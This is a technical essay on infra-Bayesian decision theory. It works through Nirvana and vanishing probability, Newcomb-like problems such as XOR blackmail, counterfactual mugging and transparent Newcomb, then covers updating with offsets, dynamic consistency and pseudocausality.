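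Supracontributions can also express degrees of membership, which credal sets can't. For example, suppose a set contains the probability distribution that gives 0.8 to one outcome and 0.2 to another, together with all smaller contributions. The even distribution, with 0.5 for each outcome, is not in this set, but multiplying it by 0.4 gives 0.2 to each outcome, which is. No larger multiple is in the set, so the even distribution belongs to it to degree 0.4.

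Let *V* be the worst-case loss over the set. If the true distribution belongs to degree *p*, then *p* times its expected loss is at most *V*, so its expected loss is at most *V*/*p*. At degree 0.4, the limit is 2.5 × *V*. The agent's guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the degree falls, whereas a credal set gives a guarantee only if it contains the true distribution.

To describe a predictor, the theory uses a *state* with two parts, a forecast policy and the observations so far in the current episode. At the start the adversary may choose any forecast, and there are no observations. After that, the state and the agent's act together determine a supracontribution over the next state, from which the adversary picks a member. There are three cases:

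- The act is the one that the forecast policy prescribes. Then ν gives the probabilities of the next observation, which joins the observations in the state. The forecast stays the same.
- The act departs from the forecast policy. Then the only member available is the contribution that gives 0 to everything, and all the probability on this branch vanishes.
- The episode has ended. Then the adversary chooses a new forecast, and the list of observations is empty again.

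A *copolicy* is a full plan for the adversary's picks. Together with the agent's policy, it determines a contribution over complete histories. Its total probability may be less than 1, since every contradiction along the way removes some.

Vanishing probability has the same effect as a maximal reward because the theory measures outcomes as losses from 0 to 1, with the maximal reward being a loss of 0. Suppose the agent departs from the forecast with probability 0.3. With Nirvana, that branch keeps its probability but has no loss, so it adds 0.3 × 0 = 0 to the expected loss. With vanishing probability, the branch has probability 0, so it also adds nothing, whatever its loss would have been. In both versions, the adversary, which aims for a high expected loss, gains nothing from the 0.3 probability it put on that branch.

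The equivalence depends on counting in losses. Suppose the agent counted in rewards and simply deleted the 0.3. It would then lose all the reward on that branch, as if a contradiction were the worst possible outcome, and the adversary would try to forecast wrongly. To get the same answer in rewards, the agent has to credit itself with 0.3 for the deleted branch, which amounts to putting Nirvana back. (Appel and Kosoy first used an infinite reward. That differs from both versions when a departure is very unlikely.)

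### Newcomb's problem in losses

Suppose the predictor is perfect, and let the loss be 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000. If the agent one-boxes and the adversary forecasts one-boxing, the loss is 0. If the adversary forecasts two-boxing, the agent's act contradicts the forecast and the total probability is 0, so the expected loss is again 0. The worst-case expected loss for one-boxing is therefore 0.

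If the agent two-boxes, a one-boxing forecast gives an expected loss of 0 because every term in the expectation is zero, and a two-boxing forecast gives a loss of 1. The adversary chooses the two-boxing forecast, so the worst-case loss is 1 and the agent should take one box.

On this scale, the adversary has no reason to forecast a one-boxer correctly, since either forecast gives a loss of 0. They tie because the scale treats $1,000,000 as the best possible result. If a loss of 0 stands for $1,001,000 instead, a correctly forecast one-boxer has a loss of about 0.001, so the adversary strictly prefers the correct forecast. The recommendation is the same on either scale.

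### XOR blackmail

In Newcomb's problem, EDT and the new construction agree. They disagree in *XOR blackmail*, in which the agent receives a message before it acts. (XOR is the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.)

There is a 1% chance that the agent's house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent perfectly. The blackmailer writes a letter that asks for $1,000 and claims that exactly one of these statements is true:

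- There are no termites, and you will pay.
- There are termites, and you will not pay.

The blackmailer sends the letter only if this claim is true. An agent whose policy is to pay therefore gets the letter when the house has no termites, which is 99% of the time. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets it when there are termites, which is 1% of the time.

EDT pays because, given the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites, so it costs only $1,000, while refusing is conclusive evidence of $1,000,000 in damage. CDT refuses because paying has no effect on whether there are termites and makes the agent $1,000 poorer either way.

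Refusing is the better policy. The agent's policy affects when the letter arrives, but the chance of termites is 1% under both policies. Let the loss be 0 if the agent loses nothing, 0.001 if it pays $1,000, and 1 if it suffers the damage. Paying has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099, or $10,990, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, or $10,000.

The construction gives the following expected losses:

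| | Forecast: pays | Forecast: refuses | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent pays | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Agent refuses | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two cells with correct forecasts repeat the calculation just given. Now suppose the agent's policy is to pay but the adversary forecasts refusal. With probability 0.99 there are no termites and no letter, and the agent loses nothing. With probability 0.01 the letter arrives and the agent pays, which contradicts the forecast, so this part vanishes. The remaining contribution has a total of 0.99 and an expected loss of 0.

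If the agent's policy is to refuse but the adversary forecasts payment, the letter arrives with probability 0.99. The agent then refuses, which contradicts the forecast, so this case is dropped. In the remaining case, with probability 0.01, there are termites and no letter, so the agent has no chance to contradict the forecast. The loss there is 1, so the expected loss is 0.01.

The worst case is 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the agent refuses. With a perfect predictor, then, the worst-case calculation selects the better policy in both Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail, whereas CDT does not in the first and EDT does not in the second. The calculation also favours paying in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor rewards agents who would have paid if a coin had landed the other way.

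XOR blackmail also shows that a wrong forecast is not always entirely impossible. A policy can contradict the forecast after some observations and agree with it after others. The construction removes only the cases where the agent actually does something the forecast ruled out.

### Deriving Nirvana from a description of the whole world

In 2021, Appel found that Nirvana follows from a natural way of translating between two kinds of hypothesis. Appel had at first regarded it as something of a hack, and in the account so far it looks like a device added because it gave the right answers.

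A *first-person* hypothesis takes the agent's policy as an input and returns what the agent will observe. Every hypothesis so far has been first-person. A *third-person* hypothesis describes the whole world, including the agent, and has no input for what the agent does. To find out what would follow from a choice, one has to condition the third-person hypothesis on the agent having made that choice.

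A Bayesian update deletes the possibilities that conflict with the information, then scales up the rest so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Appel notes that a Bayesian could skip the scaling without changing any decision, because it multiplies the value of every option by the same number. With a set of distributions, the scaling matters more, because the deleted part differs from one distribution to another.

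For example, suppose an agent has two distributions in its set and learns that an event occurred. The event had probability 0.2 under one distribution and 0.8 under the other, and under both the agent expects a reward of 0.5 if the event occurs. If the agent discards the outcomes in which the event doesn't occur, the distributions are worth 0.1 and 0.4, so the adversary picks the one under which the event was unlikely, which seems backwards. If the agent instead assigns a reward of 1 to those outcomes, the distributions are worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9 and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the adversary picks the one under which the event was likely.

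Appel proved that this second method is equivalent to leaving unchanged every possibility that fits the information and sending every other possibility to a contradiction. When outcomes are measured in losses, it deletes the possibilities that don't fit, without rescaling the rest.

For Newcomb's problem, a third-person hypothesis can contain two descriptions of the world, one in which the agent one-boxes and the box is full, and one in which it two-boxes and the box is empty. Updating on one-boxing leaves the first description unchanged and replaces the second with a credit of 1, the maximal reward. Updating on two-boxing does the reverse. This gives the payoff table with Nirvana in the mismatched cells, even though the hypothesis does not include Nirvana.

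The translation also works one step at a time. Let the state be a complete history of acts and observations, fixed in advance. If the agent's act matches the next act in that history, the agent receives the next observation. If it doesn't, the act contradicts the history, and the agent gets the maximal reward. Appel points out a similar feature of modal decision theory, in which agents reason by searching for proofs. If an agent proves that it will not take some act, it can prove anything from the assumption that it does, including that the act leads to the highest possible utility.

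This credit works for updates on the agent's own choices, because an agent that has settled on one policy no longer cares how it would have done under another. Updates on observations require a different credit.

### When the agent predicts itself too confidently

The derivation has a condition, which Appel illustrates with the *cosmic ray problem*. An agent can go left for a reward of 0.4 or right for a reward of 0.5. A cosmic ray has a small chance of reversing its choice and corrupting its later decisions, which makes the reward 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, and thinks that if it went right, a cosmic ray would be the reason. Under EDT it goes left, because going right is evidence of a cosmic ray, and this choice confirms its belief that it was unlikely to go right.

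Suppose a third-person hypothesis is a single distribution that assigns probability 0.999 to going left normally and 0.001 to going right because of a ray. After the update, going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006, and going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999. The agent goes right, which happens to be the better path, but nearly all of that value is credit for doing something unexpected. By the same reasoning, an agent that was confident it would never launch nuclear weapons would have a strong incentive to launch them.

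Appel fixes this by leaving the agent's choice open. The hypothesis contains one distribution in which the agent almost always goes left and another in which it almost always goes right, with a 0.001 chance of a cosmic ray in each. Going left is again worth 0.4006 in the worst case. Going right is worth 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005, because the adversary now picks the second distribution. If going right actually caused the cosmic ray, the second distribution would include that effect, and going right would be worth 0.

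A prior over several hypotheses also weakens the incentive to surprise. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.1 to a hypothesis under which it never launches the weapons, and weight 0.9 to a hypothesis that includes a distribution in which it certainly launches them and gets a reward of 0. Launching is then worth at most 0.1 in the worst case, so any policy with a guaranteed value above 0.1 is better.

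So Nirvana doesn't have to be assumed separately, but the agent must start with complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy. Appel justifies this by arguing that the agent can look at any forecast of its own behaviour and then do something else. The part of the agent that forms beliefs is therefore like someone predicting an opponent with more computing power, and has good reason not to assign probabilities to what the agent will do.

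### Whether the answer is put in by hand

In the interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes, like Newcomb's problem". In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, adamShimi (2021) makes the milder claim that the framework has decision-theoretic properties that matter in problems like Newcomb's. One critic doubts that the theory contributes anything to the solution, arguing that the construction gives certain cases an enormous reward only so that the worst-case rule will ignore them, and that it would be simpler to exclude those cases at the start. On this view, the agent one-boxes only because the setup already includes the assumption that forecasts match choices.

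The critic is right about Newcomb's problem. Crossing out the cells where the prediction and the action differ is enough to favour one-boxing, and EDT gives the same answer if the agent assigns zero probability to mispredictions. The construction is equivalent to a single ordinary environment in which one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Kosoy accepts that an ordinary reinforcement learner would learn to one-box if the game were repeated.

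XOR blackmail shows that the construction differs from EDT, since EDT pays and the construction refuses, but it doesn't answer the objection. The critic can cross out the mismatched cells in that table too, and compare 0.01099 with 0.01. Anyone who knows ν can always do this by calculating the expected loss of each policy together with its own forecast and choosing the policy with the lowest loss, which is how a Newcombian problem defines an optimal policy. The construction never finds a better policy than this direct method, and it can find a worse one when forecasts concern situations that never arise.

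Kosoy first replies that the theory does not need Nirvana, because the probability of contradictory histories can vanish instead. This removes the arbitrary-looking reward, but it is a weak answer to the objection. The two versions give the same expected losses, and deleting contradictory histories relies on the same assumption as rewarding them.

Appel's translation does more, because it derives the treatment of contradictions from a general method of updating. But it still takes the match between forecast and choice as an input, since its third-person hypothesis for Newcomb's problem includes only "one-boxes, full" and "two-boxes, empty". This seems unavoidable, because the predictor's accuracy is part of the problem and every theory has to represent it somewhere. It also seems harmless, because EDT and CDT start from a description of the predictor too, and each still misses the better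 policy in one of the two problems.

Kosoy's main reply is that the objection misunderstands the purpose of the thought experiments, which is to find situations where formal accounts of agency give bad answers. In Kosoy's view, the accounts worth examining are those of agents that learn. CDT and EDT assume that the agent already knows how the world works, in whatever form the theory requires. The person who crosses out cells by hand also already knows that there is a predictor and what it responds to. A set of environments, by contrast, is a hypothesis that an agent can hold alongside others and test by acting. According to Kosoy, an ordinary reinforcement learner fails to reach the best possible reward in some repeated games of this kind, while an infra-Bayesian learner reaches it in a broad class of them.

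The critic agreed that the attention to learning was a real insight but was not persuaded about the rest, and put this down to a basic difference in philosophical approach. The disagreement is largely about what a solution should provide. The construction does little to explain *why* an agent may reason as though its choice settled what a predictor did earlier, because it takes that connection for granted. It is a serious candidate if a solution should instead provide hypotheses and a decision rule that a learner can use without anyone pointing out the predictor, and its merits then depend on what such learners can achieve.

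### The same answer from the best case

An optimistic agent can also choose one box. Suppose a misprediction leads to an infinitely bad outcome instead of Nirvana, and the agent judges each policy by its *best* case. A misprediction is then never the best case, so the best case is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Kosoy confirmed in a discussion that this mirrored version gives the same behaviour in Newcomb's problem. Appel warned against reversing only one half of the construction. A worst-case agent that faced an infinite penalty for mispredictions would expect the penalty under both policies and have no reason to prefer either.

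In XOR blackmail, the mirrored version works only if the penalty is worse than the termite damage. Suppose the loss from a misprediction is 1, the same as the loss from termites. An optimistic agent that pays can then assume that the predictor will forecast refusal. It loses nothing 99% of the time and loses 1 when the letter arrives, so its expected loss is 0.01, the same as for refusing. With any larger penalty, refusing is strictly better.

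Rules between the two extremes do worse. In the table for XOR blackmail, the Hurwicz criterion with a weight of 3/4 on the worst case and 1/4 on the best gives paying a loss of 0.75 × 0.01099 + 0.25 × 0, or about 0.0082, and refusing a loss of 0.01. An agent that follows this rule pays the blackmailer because it gives some weight to the case in which the forecast is wrong. It pays whenever the weight on the best case is more than about 9%. The reward for mispredictions and the decision rule therefore have to be chosen together. The worst-case rule works with Nirvana because it gives no weight to the cases in which the agent would reach it.

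Problems with predictors thus give no independent reason to prefer the worst case to the best. Kosoy chooses the worst case because it comes with a guarantee that a best-case agent lacks.

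## Updating on an observation without abandoning the plan

So far the agent has compared complete policies before observing anything. An agent that acts over time also wants to revise its beliefs as observations arrive and use them to choose its next act. This leads to the same acts as following the best plan from the start if the agent uses a single probability distribution, but it may not if the agent uses a set of distributions. An agent that departs from its plan loses the guarantee that made the plan attractive.

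### A plan that conditioning reverses

Updating a set of priors by the obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each one separately, can go wrong. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives an example. An urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets a reward of 1. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red and gets 1 if the bet is correct.

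The agent gives black a probability of 1/3. It lets the probability of red, *r*, range from 1/4 to 5/12, which leaves 2/3 − *r* for yellow. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, so before the draw its probability of winning is 2/3 whatever *r* is. A plan to bet on black wins with probability 1 − *r*, which could be as low as 7/12. The agent therefore plans to bet on red.

Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and conditions every distribution on that fact. The probability of red then ranges from 3/7 to 5/9, and the probability of black from 4/9 to 4/7. The worst case is about 0.429 for red and 0.444 for black, so the agent bets on black.

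The plan fails because the worst case for red changes. The adversary sets *r* to 1/4, which makes red rare but yellow common. Before the draw, the extra chance of yellow exactly offset the smaller chance of red. Once the agent has dropped yellow from its calculation, the adversary can make red rare without that offset.

*Dynamic consistency* requires that updating never reverse a plan in this way. If an agent prefers a plan at the start and an event then occurs, the agent must still find the rest of the plan at least as good as every available alternative that would have had the same results if the event had not occurred. Hanany and Klibanoff include this last condition to exclude preferences that come only from hindsight, as when an agent that has spread its money over several bets wishes, once one of them wins, that it had staked everything on that one.

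Inconsistency can cost the agent money. If the prize is $100 and the agent values money linearly, the plan to bet on red is worth $66.67 in advance and the plan to bet on black is worth $58.33. An agent that foresaw its change of mind would pay up to $8.33 to have someone else place the bet.

Conditioning in a different way won't solve the problem if the new rule still ignores what yellow pays. Suppose yellow pays nothing. A bet on black then wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on red might win with probability only 1/4, so the agent plans to bet on black. Once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it faces the same two bets with the same information as when yellow paid 1. An agent that considers only what can still happen must choose the same bet in both cases, so it must abandon one of its two plans.

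### Storing the value of excluded branches

Appel and Kosoy's update rule keeps track of what the agent would have received if the observation had been different. Each member of the set becomes a pair (*m*, *b*). The *measure* *m* is like a contribution, except that its numbers may add up to more than 1. The *offset* *b* is the expected reward from branches that earlier observations have ruled out. At the start, *m* is an ordinary probability distribution and *b* is 0.

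Write *m*(*f*) for the expected reward of an option *f* under *m*. The pair values the option at *m*(*f*) + *b*, and the agent takes the lowest such value over the set. When the agent observes *L*, each pair changes as follows:

(*m*, *b*) → (*m* restricted to *L*, *b* + the expected reward under *m* of the branches outside *L*)

In the urn example where yellow pays 1, each member keeps a weight of 1/3 on black and *r* on red, and its offset is 2/3 − *r*. A bet on red is worth *r* + (2/3 − *r*) = 2/3 for every member. A bet on black is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − *r*) = 1 − *r*, or 7/12 in the worst case. These values are the same as before the draw, so the agent still bets on red. The adversary gains nothing by making red rare, because lowering *r* raises the offset by the same amount.

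The agent then rescales by subtracting the worst-case value of getting a reward of 0 from now on and dividing by the difference between the worst-case values of getting 1 and getting 0. In the urn example, getting 0 is worth 1/4 in the worst case, which is the smallest offset, and getting 1 is worth 1. The agent subtracts 1/4 and divides by 3/4, which gives 5/9 for red and 4/9 for black. The same rescaling applies to every option, so it never changes their order.

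When the set has only one member, the rule is Bayes' rule. For example, if the only member is *r* = 5/12, the measure is 1/3 on black and 5/12 on red, and the offset is 1/4. Removing the offset and dividing the measure by 3/4, the probability of the observation, gives the ordinary conditional probabilities, 4/9 for black and 5/9 for red. A Bayesian can ignore the excluded branches because they add the same amount to the value of every option. In a larger set, the offsets differ between members, so they affect which member is the worst case for each option.

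The rule is simpler to program than it may seem, at least for small problems. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the update before rescaling is linear, so it maps straight lines to straight lines and creates no new corners in the set. Their program therefore stores and updates only the corners that can be worst cases. For the urn, it would need only two pairs, one for *r* = 1/4 and one for *r* = 5/12.

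Kosoy credits economists with an equivalent rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler had published much earlier in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* describes the family of rules this rule belongs to. To compare two options after an event, the agent pairs each with the same fixed result *h* for the case where the event doesn't happen, then compares the pairs using its original preferences. If *h* is what the agent's plan would have yielded, the agent makes the same choices as under the infra-Bayesian rule.

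But Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured a different *h*, the best possible prize. For a broad class of sets, this amounts to keeping only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability, and conditioning those. In the urn only *r* = 5/12 survives, so the agent bets on red whether or not yellow pays. That respects the plan when yellow pays 1 and reverses it when yellow pays nothing. Hanany and Klibanoff therefore list this maximum-likelihood rule among the inconsistent ones. (The best prize is also the credit that produces Nirvana when an agent updates on its own choice.)

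### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

CDT and EDT both refuse because paying now costs $100 and gains them nothing. UDT pays because it follows the policy that had the highest expected utility under its prior.

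Let the loss be 0 for gaining $10,000, 1 for losing $100, and 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990, for neither. Before the coin lands, a policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A policy of refusing has a loss of 0.990 whichever way the coin lands. In dollars, paying is worth $4,950 on average and refusing is worth $0.

The set of environments gives the same values. If the agent pays but the adversary forecasts refusal, the heads branch drops out because it contradicts the forecast. The tails branch leaves a loss of 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495, which is less than the 0.5 from a correct forecast, so the adversary prefers to forecast correctly. If the agent refuses but the adversary forecasts payment, the heads branch drops out for the same reason and tails yields the $10,000. The expected loss is then 0, so the adversary does better with the correct forecast, which gives a loss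 of 0.990.

The next calculation is my own and applies the update after heads. The offset is the expected loss on the excluded tails branch, and the adversary maximizes the total loss. The offset is 0.5 × 0 = 0 if the predictor forecast payment and 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 if it forecast refusal. The values below have not been rescaled.

| After heads | Forecast: pays | Forecast: refuses | Worst case |
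| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays, offset kept | 0.5 + 0 | 0 + 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuses, offset kept | 0 + 0 | 0.495 + 0.495 | 0.990 |
| Pays, offset dropped | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refuses, offset dropped | 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

With the offset, the values are still 0.5 for paying and 0.990 for refusing, so the agent pays. Without it, the values are 0.5 and 0.495, so the agent refuses. Dividing these by the probability of heads gives 1 and 0.990, the losses from handing over $100 and from keeping it. Both calculations use the same sets and the same worst-case rule. The agent pays in the first only because it still counts the $10,000 that a forecast of refusal would have cost it on tails.

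Paying is still the better policy when the predictor is fallible, unless its accuracy is close to chance or lower. If the forecast is right with probability *q* for either policy, paying is worth 5,000 × *q* − 50 dollars in advance and refusing is worth 5,000 × (1 − *q*), so paying is better when *q* is above 0.505. At 99% accuracy, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing is worth $50. The update preserves this ranking after the agent sees heads.

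It is unclear how an agent that has only seen heads could know that the predictor would have paid on tails. A participant in a discussion of the theory raised this problem, noting that a dishonest predictor could make the same claim. Kosoy answered by imagining the game repeated until the agent has seen enough payments to believe the rules. This makes it reasonable to trust the predictor, but the agent still has to decide whether a loss it escaped or a gain it missed should count once the coin has landed.

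### What the updated belief depends on

An ordinary posterior depends on the prior and the evidence, but an infra-Bayesian posterior also depends on the agent's rewards. For example, with the same prior and observation, the updated value of a bet on black is 4/9 when yellow pays 1 and 4/7 when yellow pays nothing. In the second case, every offset is 0 and getting a reward of 1 from then on is worth 7/12 in the worst case, so the bet is worth (1/3)/(7/12) = 4/7.

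The payoff for yellow also affects how the agent weighs whole hypotheses. An agent with several hypotheses multiplies each one's weight by the divisor used to rescale it, where Bayes' rule would use the probability of the observation. For the vague hypothesis about the urn, the divisor is 3/4 when yellow pays 1 and 7/12 when yellow pays nothing. Suppose the agent also considers the exact hypothesis that there are 40 balls of each colour, and starts with equal weight on the two. The exact hypothesis gives "not yellow" a probability of 2/3 in either case. After the observation, the vague hypothesis has a weight of about 0.53 if yellow would have paid and 0.47 if it wouldn't, so whether the observation favours that hypothesis depends on a prize the agent can no longer win.

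This is awkward, but it also happens without offsets. Hanany and Klibanoff's own rules keep ordinary probability distributions, and restore consistency by choosing which of the original distributions to condition. Suppose the agent can also take a hedge that pays 19/36 whether the ball is black or red, with the same payment on yellow as the other bets. The hedge is not the best plan in either version of the urn. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, it can keep to its plan only if it gives black a probability of at least 19/36 when yellow pays nothing, and at most 17/36 when yellow pays 1. No single updated set can satisfy both requirements.

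The update also depends on what the agent would have done on the branches that the observation excluded. Suppose the agent sees how a fair coin landed, then says "heads" or "tails". It considers two environments. In the first, it gets 1 for naming the face that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin landed tails, whatever it says. If the coin landed heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

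If the agent plans to say "tails" on tails, the offsets after heads are 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. On heads, saying "tails" then has a worst-case value of 0.5, and saying "heads" has a worst-case value of 0.25. If the agent instead plans to say "heads" on tails, the offsets are 0 and 0.25, and the worst-case values are 0 for saying "tails" and 0.25 for saying "heads". The best response to heads therefore depends on what the agent planned to say on tails, even though it will never carry out that part of the plan once it has seen heads. The agent therefore has to choose its policy as a whole.

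### Whether consistency is worth the price

One critic thought that an agent should not let its earlier plan override its later judgement. In the coin example, suppose saying "heads" on heads earns 0.1 in the second environment instead of 0. An agent that has seen heads can guarantee 0.1 by saying "heads", while saying "tails" guarantees nothing. Yet the infra-Bayesian agent says "tails", because before the agent sees the coin, the policy of always saying "tails" guarantees 0.5 and matching the coin guarantees only 0.3.

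Kosoy replied that the same complaint applies to Bayes' rule, since a prior is also subjective and nothing forces a later self to stay faithful to it. The comparison has some force, because dynamic consistency is the main justification for Bayes' rule. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that if an expected-utility maximiser updates to a new probability distribution after each event and is dynamically consistent, the new distributions must be the Bayesian ones. The infra-Bayesian rule follows from the same requirement when beliefs are sets. But a Bayesian can stay consistent without considering the branches it has excluded.

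I find the critic's case fairly strong if the coin is flipped only once. It is weaker if the game repeats in a fixed environment, because an agent that always says "tails" will average at least 0.5 in the long run, while one that matches the coin may average only 0.3. The guarantees for learning agents also concern performance judged from the prior, so an agent designed to meet them has a reason to stay consistent with that prior.

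Another objection is that consistency may be too demanding for agents with limited computing power. The critic who raised it argued that the strongest arguments for consistency involve bets that exploit an agent as it returns to much the same situation, and that an agent doesn't do this if it has changed its whole way of modelling the world. People also change their plans as they learn, and a theory meant to describe them may have to allow this. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets, but accepted one exception, where an earlier self has reason to trust a later self's reasoning more than its own, for example because the later self has finished a long computation.

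The alternatives also have drawbacks. An agent can ignore excluded branches and work backwards from its last decision, choosing each act given what it will do later. It then never reverses a plan it expected to carry out, but Hanany and Klibanoff's urn example shows that it can't make Ellsberg's choices in both versions of the bet. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (2018) proposes a rule of this kind, under which a conditional value depends only on what can still happen. Their agents may care *when* they learn something, as well as what they learn.

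The infra-Bayesian rule also makes conclusions harder to share. A forecaster who uses it can't publish one posterior for everyone, because the offsets contain the forecaster's own rewards. Similarly, an agent whose goals change can't simply reuse its earlier updates, because they contain its old rewards. Both can solve this by keeping the original set and the full record of observations, then recomputing the offsets for the new rewards. This keeps beliefs and values separate in the prior, but the agent no longer has a short summary that it can update and carry forward.

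How much that matters depends on whether a practical agent would use the exact rule. Kosoy has since questioned whether the theory needs a good update rule as much as it needs good learning algorithms. A practical algorithm might use something simpler. Kosoy suspects that an agent using a rule that forgets everything except the current state would lose only a limited amount of expected reward in environments where it can always get from any state to any other.

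## Predictions about situations that never arise

In Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, the agent always has some chance of contradicting a wrong forecast. But a predictor can act on its forecast in a way that prevents the situation the forecast was about. The agent then has no chance to contradict the forecast, even if it is wrong, and an agent using infra-Bayesian decision theory (IBDT) may settle for far less than it could have had.

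### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose both boxes are transparent. The first contains $1,000. The agent sees whether the second contains $1,000,000 or nothing, then takes either the second box alone or both. Each of its four policies is written with the act for an empty second box first, so an agent with the policy both/one takes both boxes if the second is empty and only the second if it is full. The predictor forecasts the whole policy and is never wrong. If the loss is again 1 minus the payoff divided by 1,001,000, it is 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000, about 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing.

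In the *empty-box* version, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing it *empty*. An agent disposed to make this seemingly pointless choice always finds the box full and can then take both. The best policy is therefore one/both, which yields $1,001,000. The policy one/one yields $1,000,000, and the other two yield $1,000.

IBDT also chooses one/both. To leave the box empty, the adversary has to forecast that the agent will take both boxes on seeing it empty. But the agent would take only one, which contradicts the forecast, so this branch is excluded and its loss doesn't count. The worst-case loss is 0 for one/both, 0.001 for one/one and 0.999 for the other two policies.

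In the *full-box* version, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects the agent to take one box when it sees that box full. The policies one/one and both/one now yield $1,000,000, both/both yields $1,000 and one/both yields nothing. The table gives the loss for each policy under each forecast, and every 0 in it comes from a contradiction.

| Agent's policy | Forecast: one/one | Forecast: one/both | Forecast: both/one | Forecast: both/both | Worst case |
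| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one/one | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| one/both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both/one | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| both/both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

An agent with the policy both/one would get a million from a perfect predictor. If the adversary instead forecasts both/both, the second box is empty and the agent takes both boxes, as forecast. The forecast is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the box is never full, so nothing contradicts the forecast and the loss of 0.999 stands. The lowest worst-case loss is therefore 0.999, and IBDT guarantees only $1,000.

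The policies both/one and both/both tie, so IBDT doesn't determine what the agent should do with a full box. If the agent happens to choose both/one, the real predictor will fill the box and the agent will get a million it did not expect. A tie-breaker that took the other forecasts into account would make that choice less likely. Under the forecasts one/one and both/one, both/both has a loss of 0 and both/one has a loss of 0.001, because a two-boxer gets the credit for contradicting a forecast of one-boxing.

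Appel and Kosoy give a rule of thumb for recognising these cases. A perfect predictor causes no trouble if the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, as when it gives up the $1,000 next to an empty box. It does cause trouble if the agent has to make a good situation worse so that it can arise, as when it gives up the $1,000 next to a full box. The agent can contradict a harmful forecast about a bad situation because the forecast brings that situation about, but a harmful forecast about a good situation prevents the situation in which the agent could contradict it.

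### Pseudocausality

The condition that separates the two versions is *pseudocausality*. For any policy π, let *C*(π) be the set of complete histories in which every act is the one that π prescribes, whatever the observations are. Let *S*(π) be the set of histories that have a probability above zero when the agent follows π and the predictor forecasts π. A Newcombian problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π\* with this property:

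for every policy π, if *S*(π) is contained in *C*(π\*), then π is also optimal.

When *S*(π) is contained in *C*(π\*), an agent that follows π always acts as π\* prescribes, so the two policies differ only in situations that the agent never reaches. Pseudocausality requires that such differences never make π worse than π\*.

The full-box version has two optimal policies, and both fail the test:

- Let π\* be both/one, and compare it with both/both. An agent that follows both/both always sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. This history is in *C*(both/one), because both/one also prescribes taking both boxes on seeing an empty one. But both/both is not optimal.
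- Let π\* be one/one, and compare it with one/both. An agent that follows one/both always sees an empty box, takes it and gets nothing. This history is in *C*(one/one), but one/both is not optimal either.

In the empty-box version, the only optimal policy is one/both. An agent following one/one sees a full box and takes one box, but one/both prescribes taking both. An agent following either of the other two policies sees an empty box and takes both, but one/both prescribes taking one. No suboptimal policy satisfies the containment, so the condition holds. The ordinary Newcomb problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging satisfy the condition for the same reason. For example, an agent that refuses to pay the mugger departs from the optimal policy whenever the coin lands heads.

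### What pseudocausality guarantees

A theorem in the 2025 version of the theory connects this condition to the agent's choices. The agent plays the problem over and over, and the loss in round *k*, counting from 0, has weight (1 − γ)γ^*k*, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The adversary may choose a new forecast in each round. If the problem is pseudocausal, then as γ approaches 1:

- the lowest worst-case loss over the set of environments approaches the lowest expected loss in the original problem, and
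- any policies that come arbitrarily close to the best worst-case loss also come arbitrarily close to the best loss in the original problem.

Half of the proof is short. The adversary can always forecast correctly, which gives the agent the same loss as in the original problem, so a policy's worst-case loss is never below its loss in the original problem. Once the first part of the theorem is proved, this bound also gives the second, since a policy whose worst-case loss is nearly optimal can't lose more than that against the real predictor.

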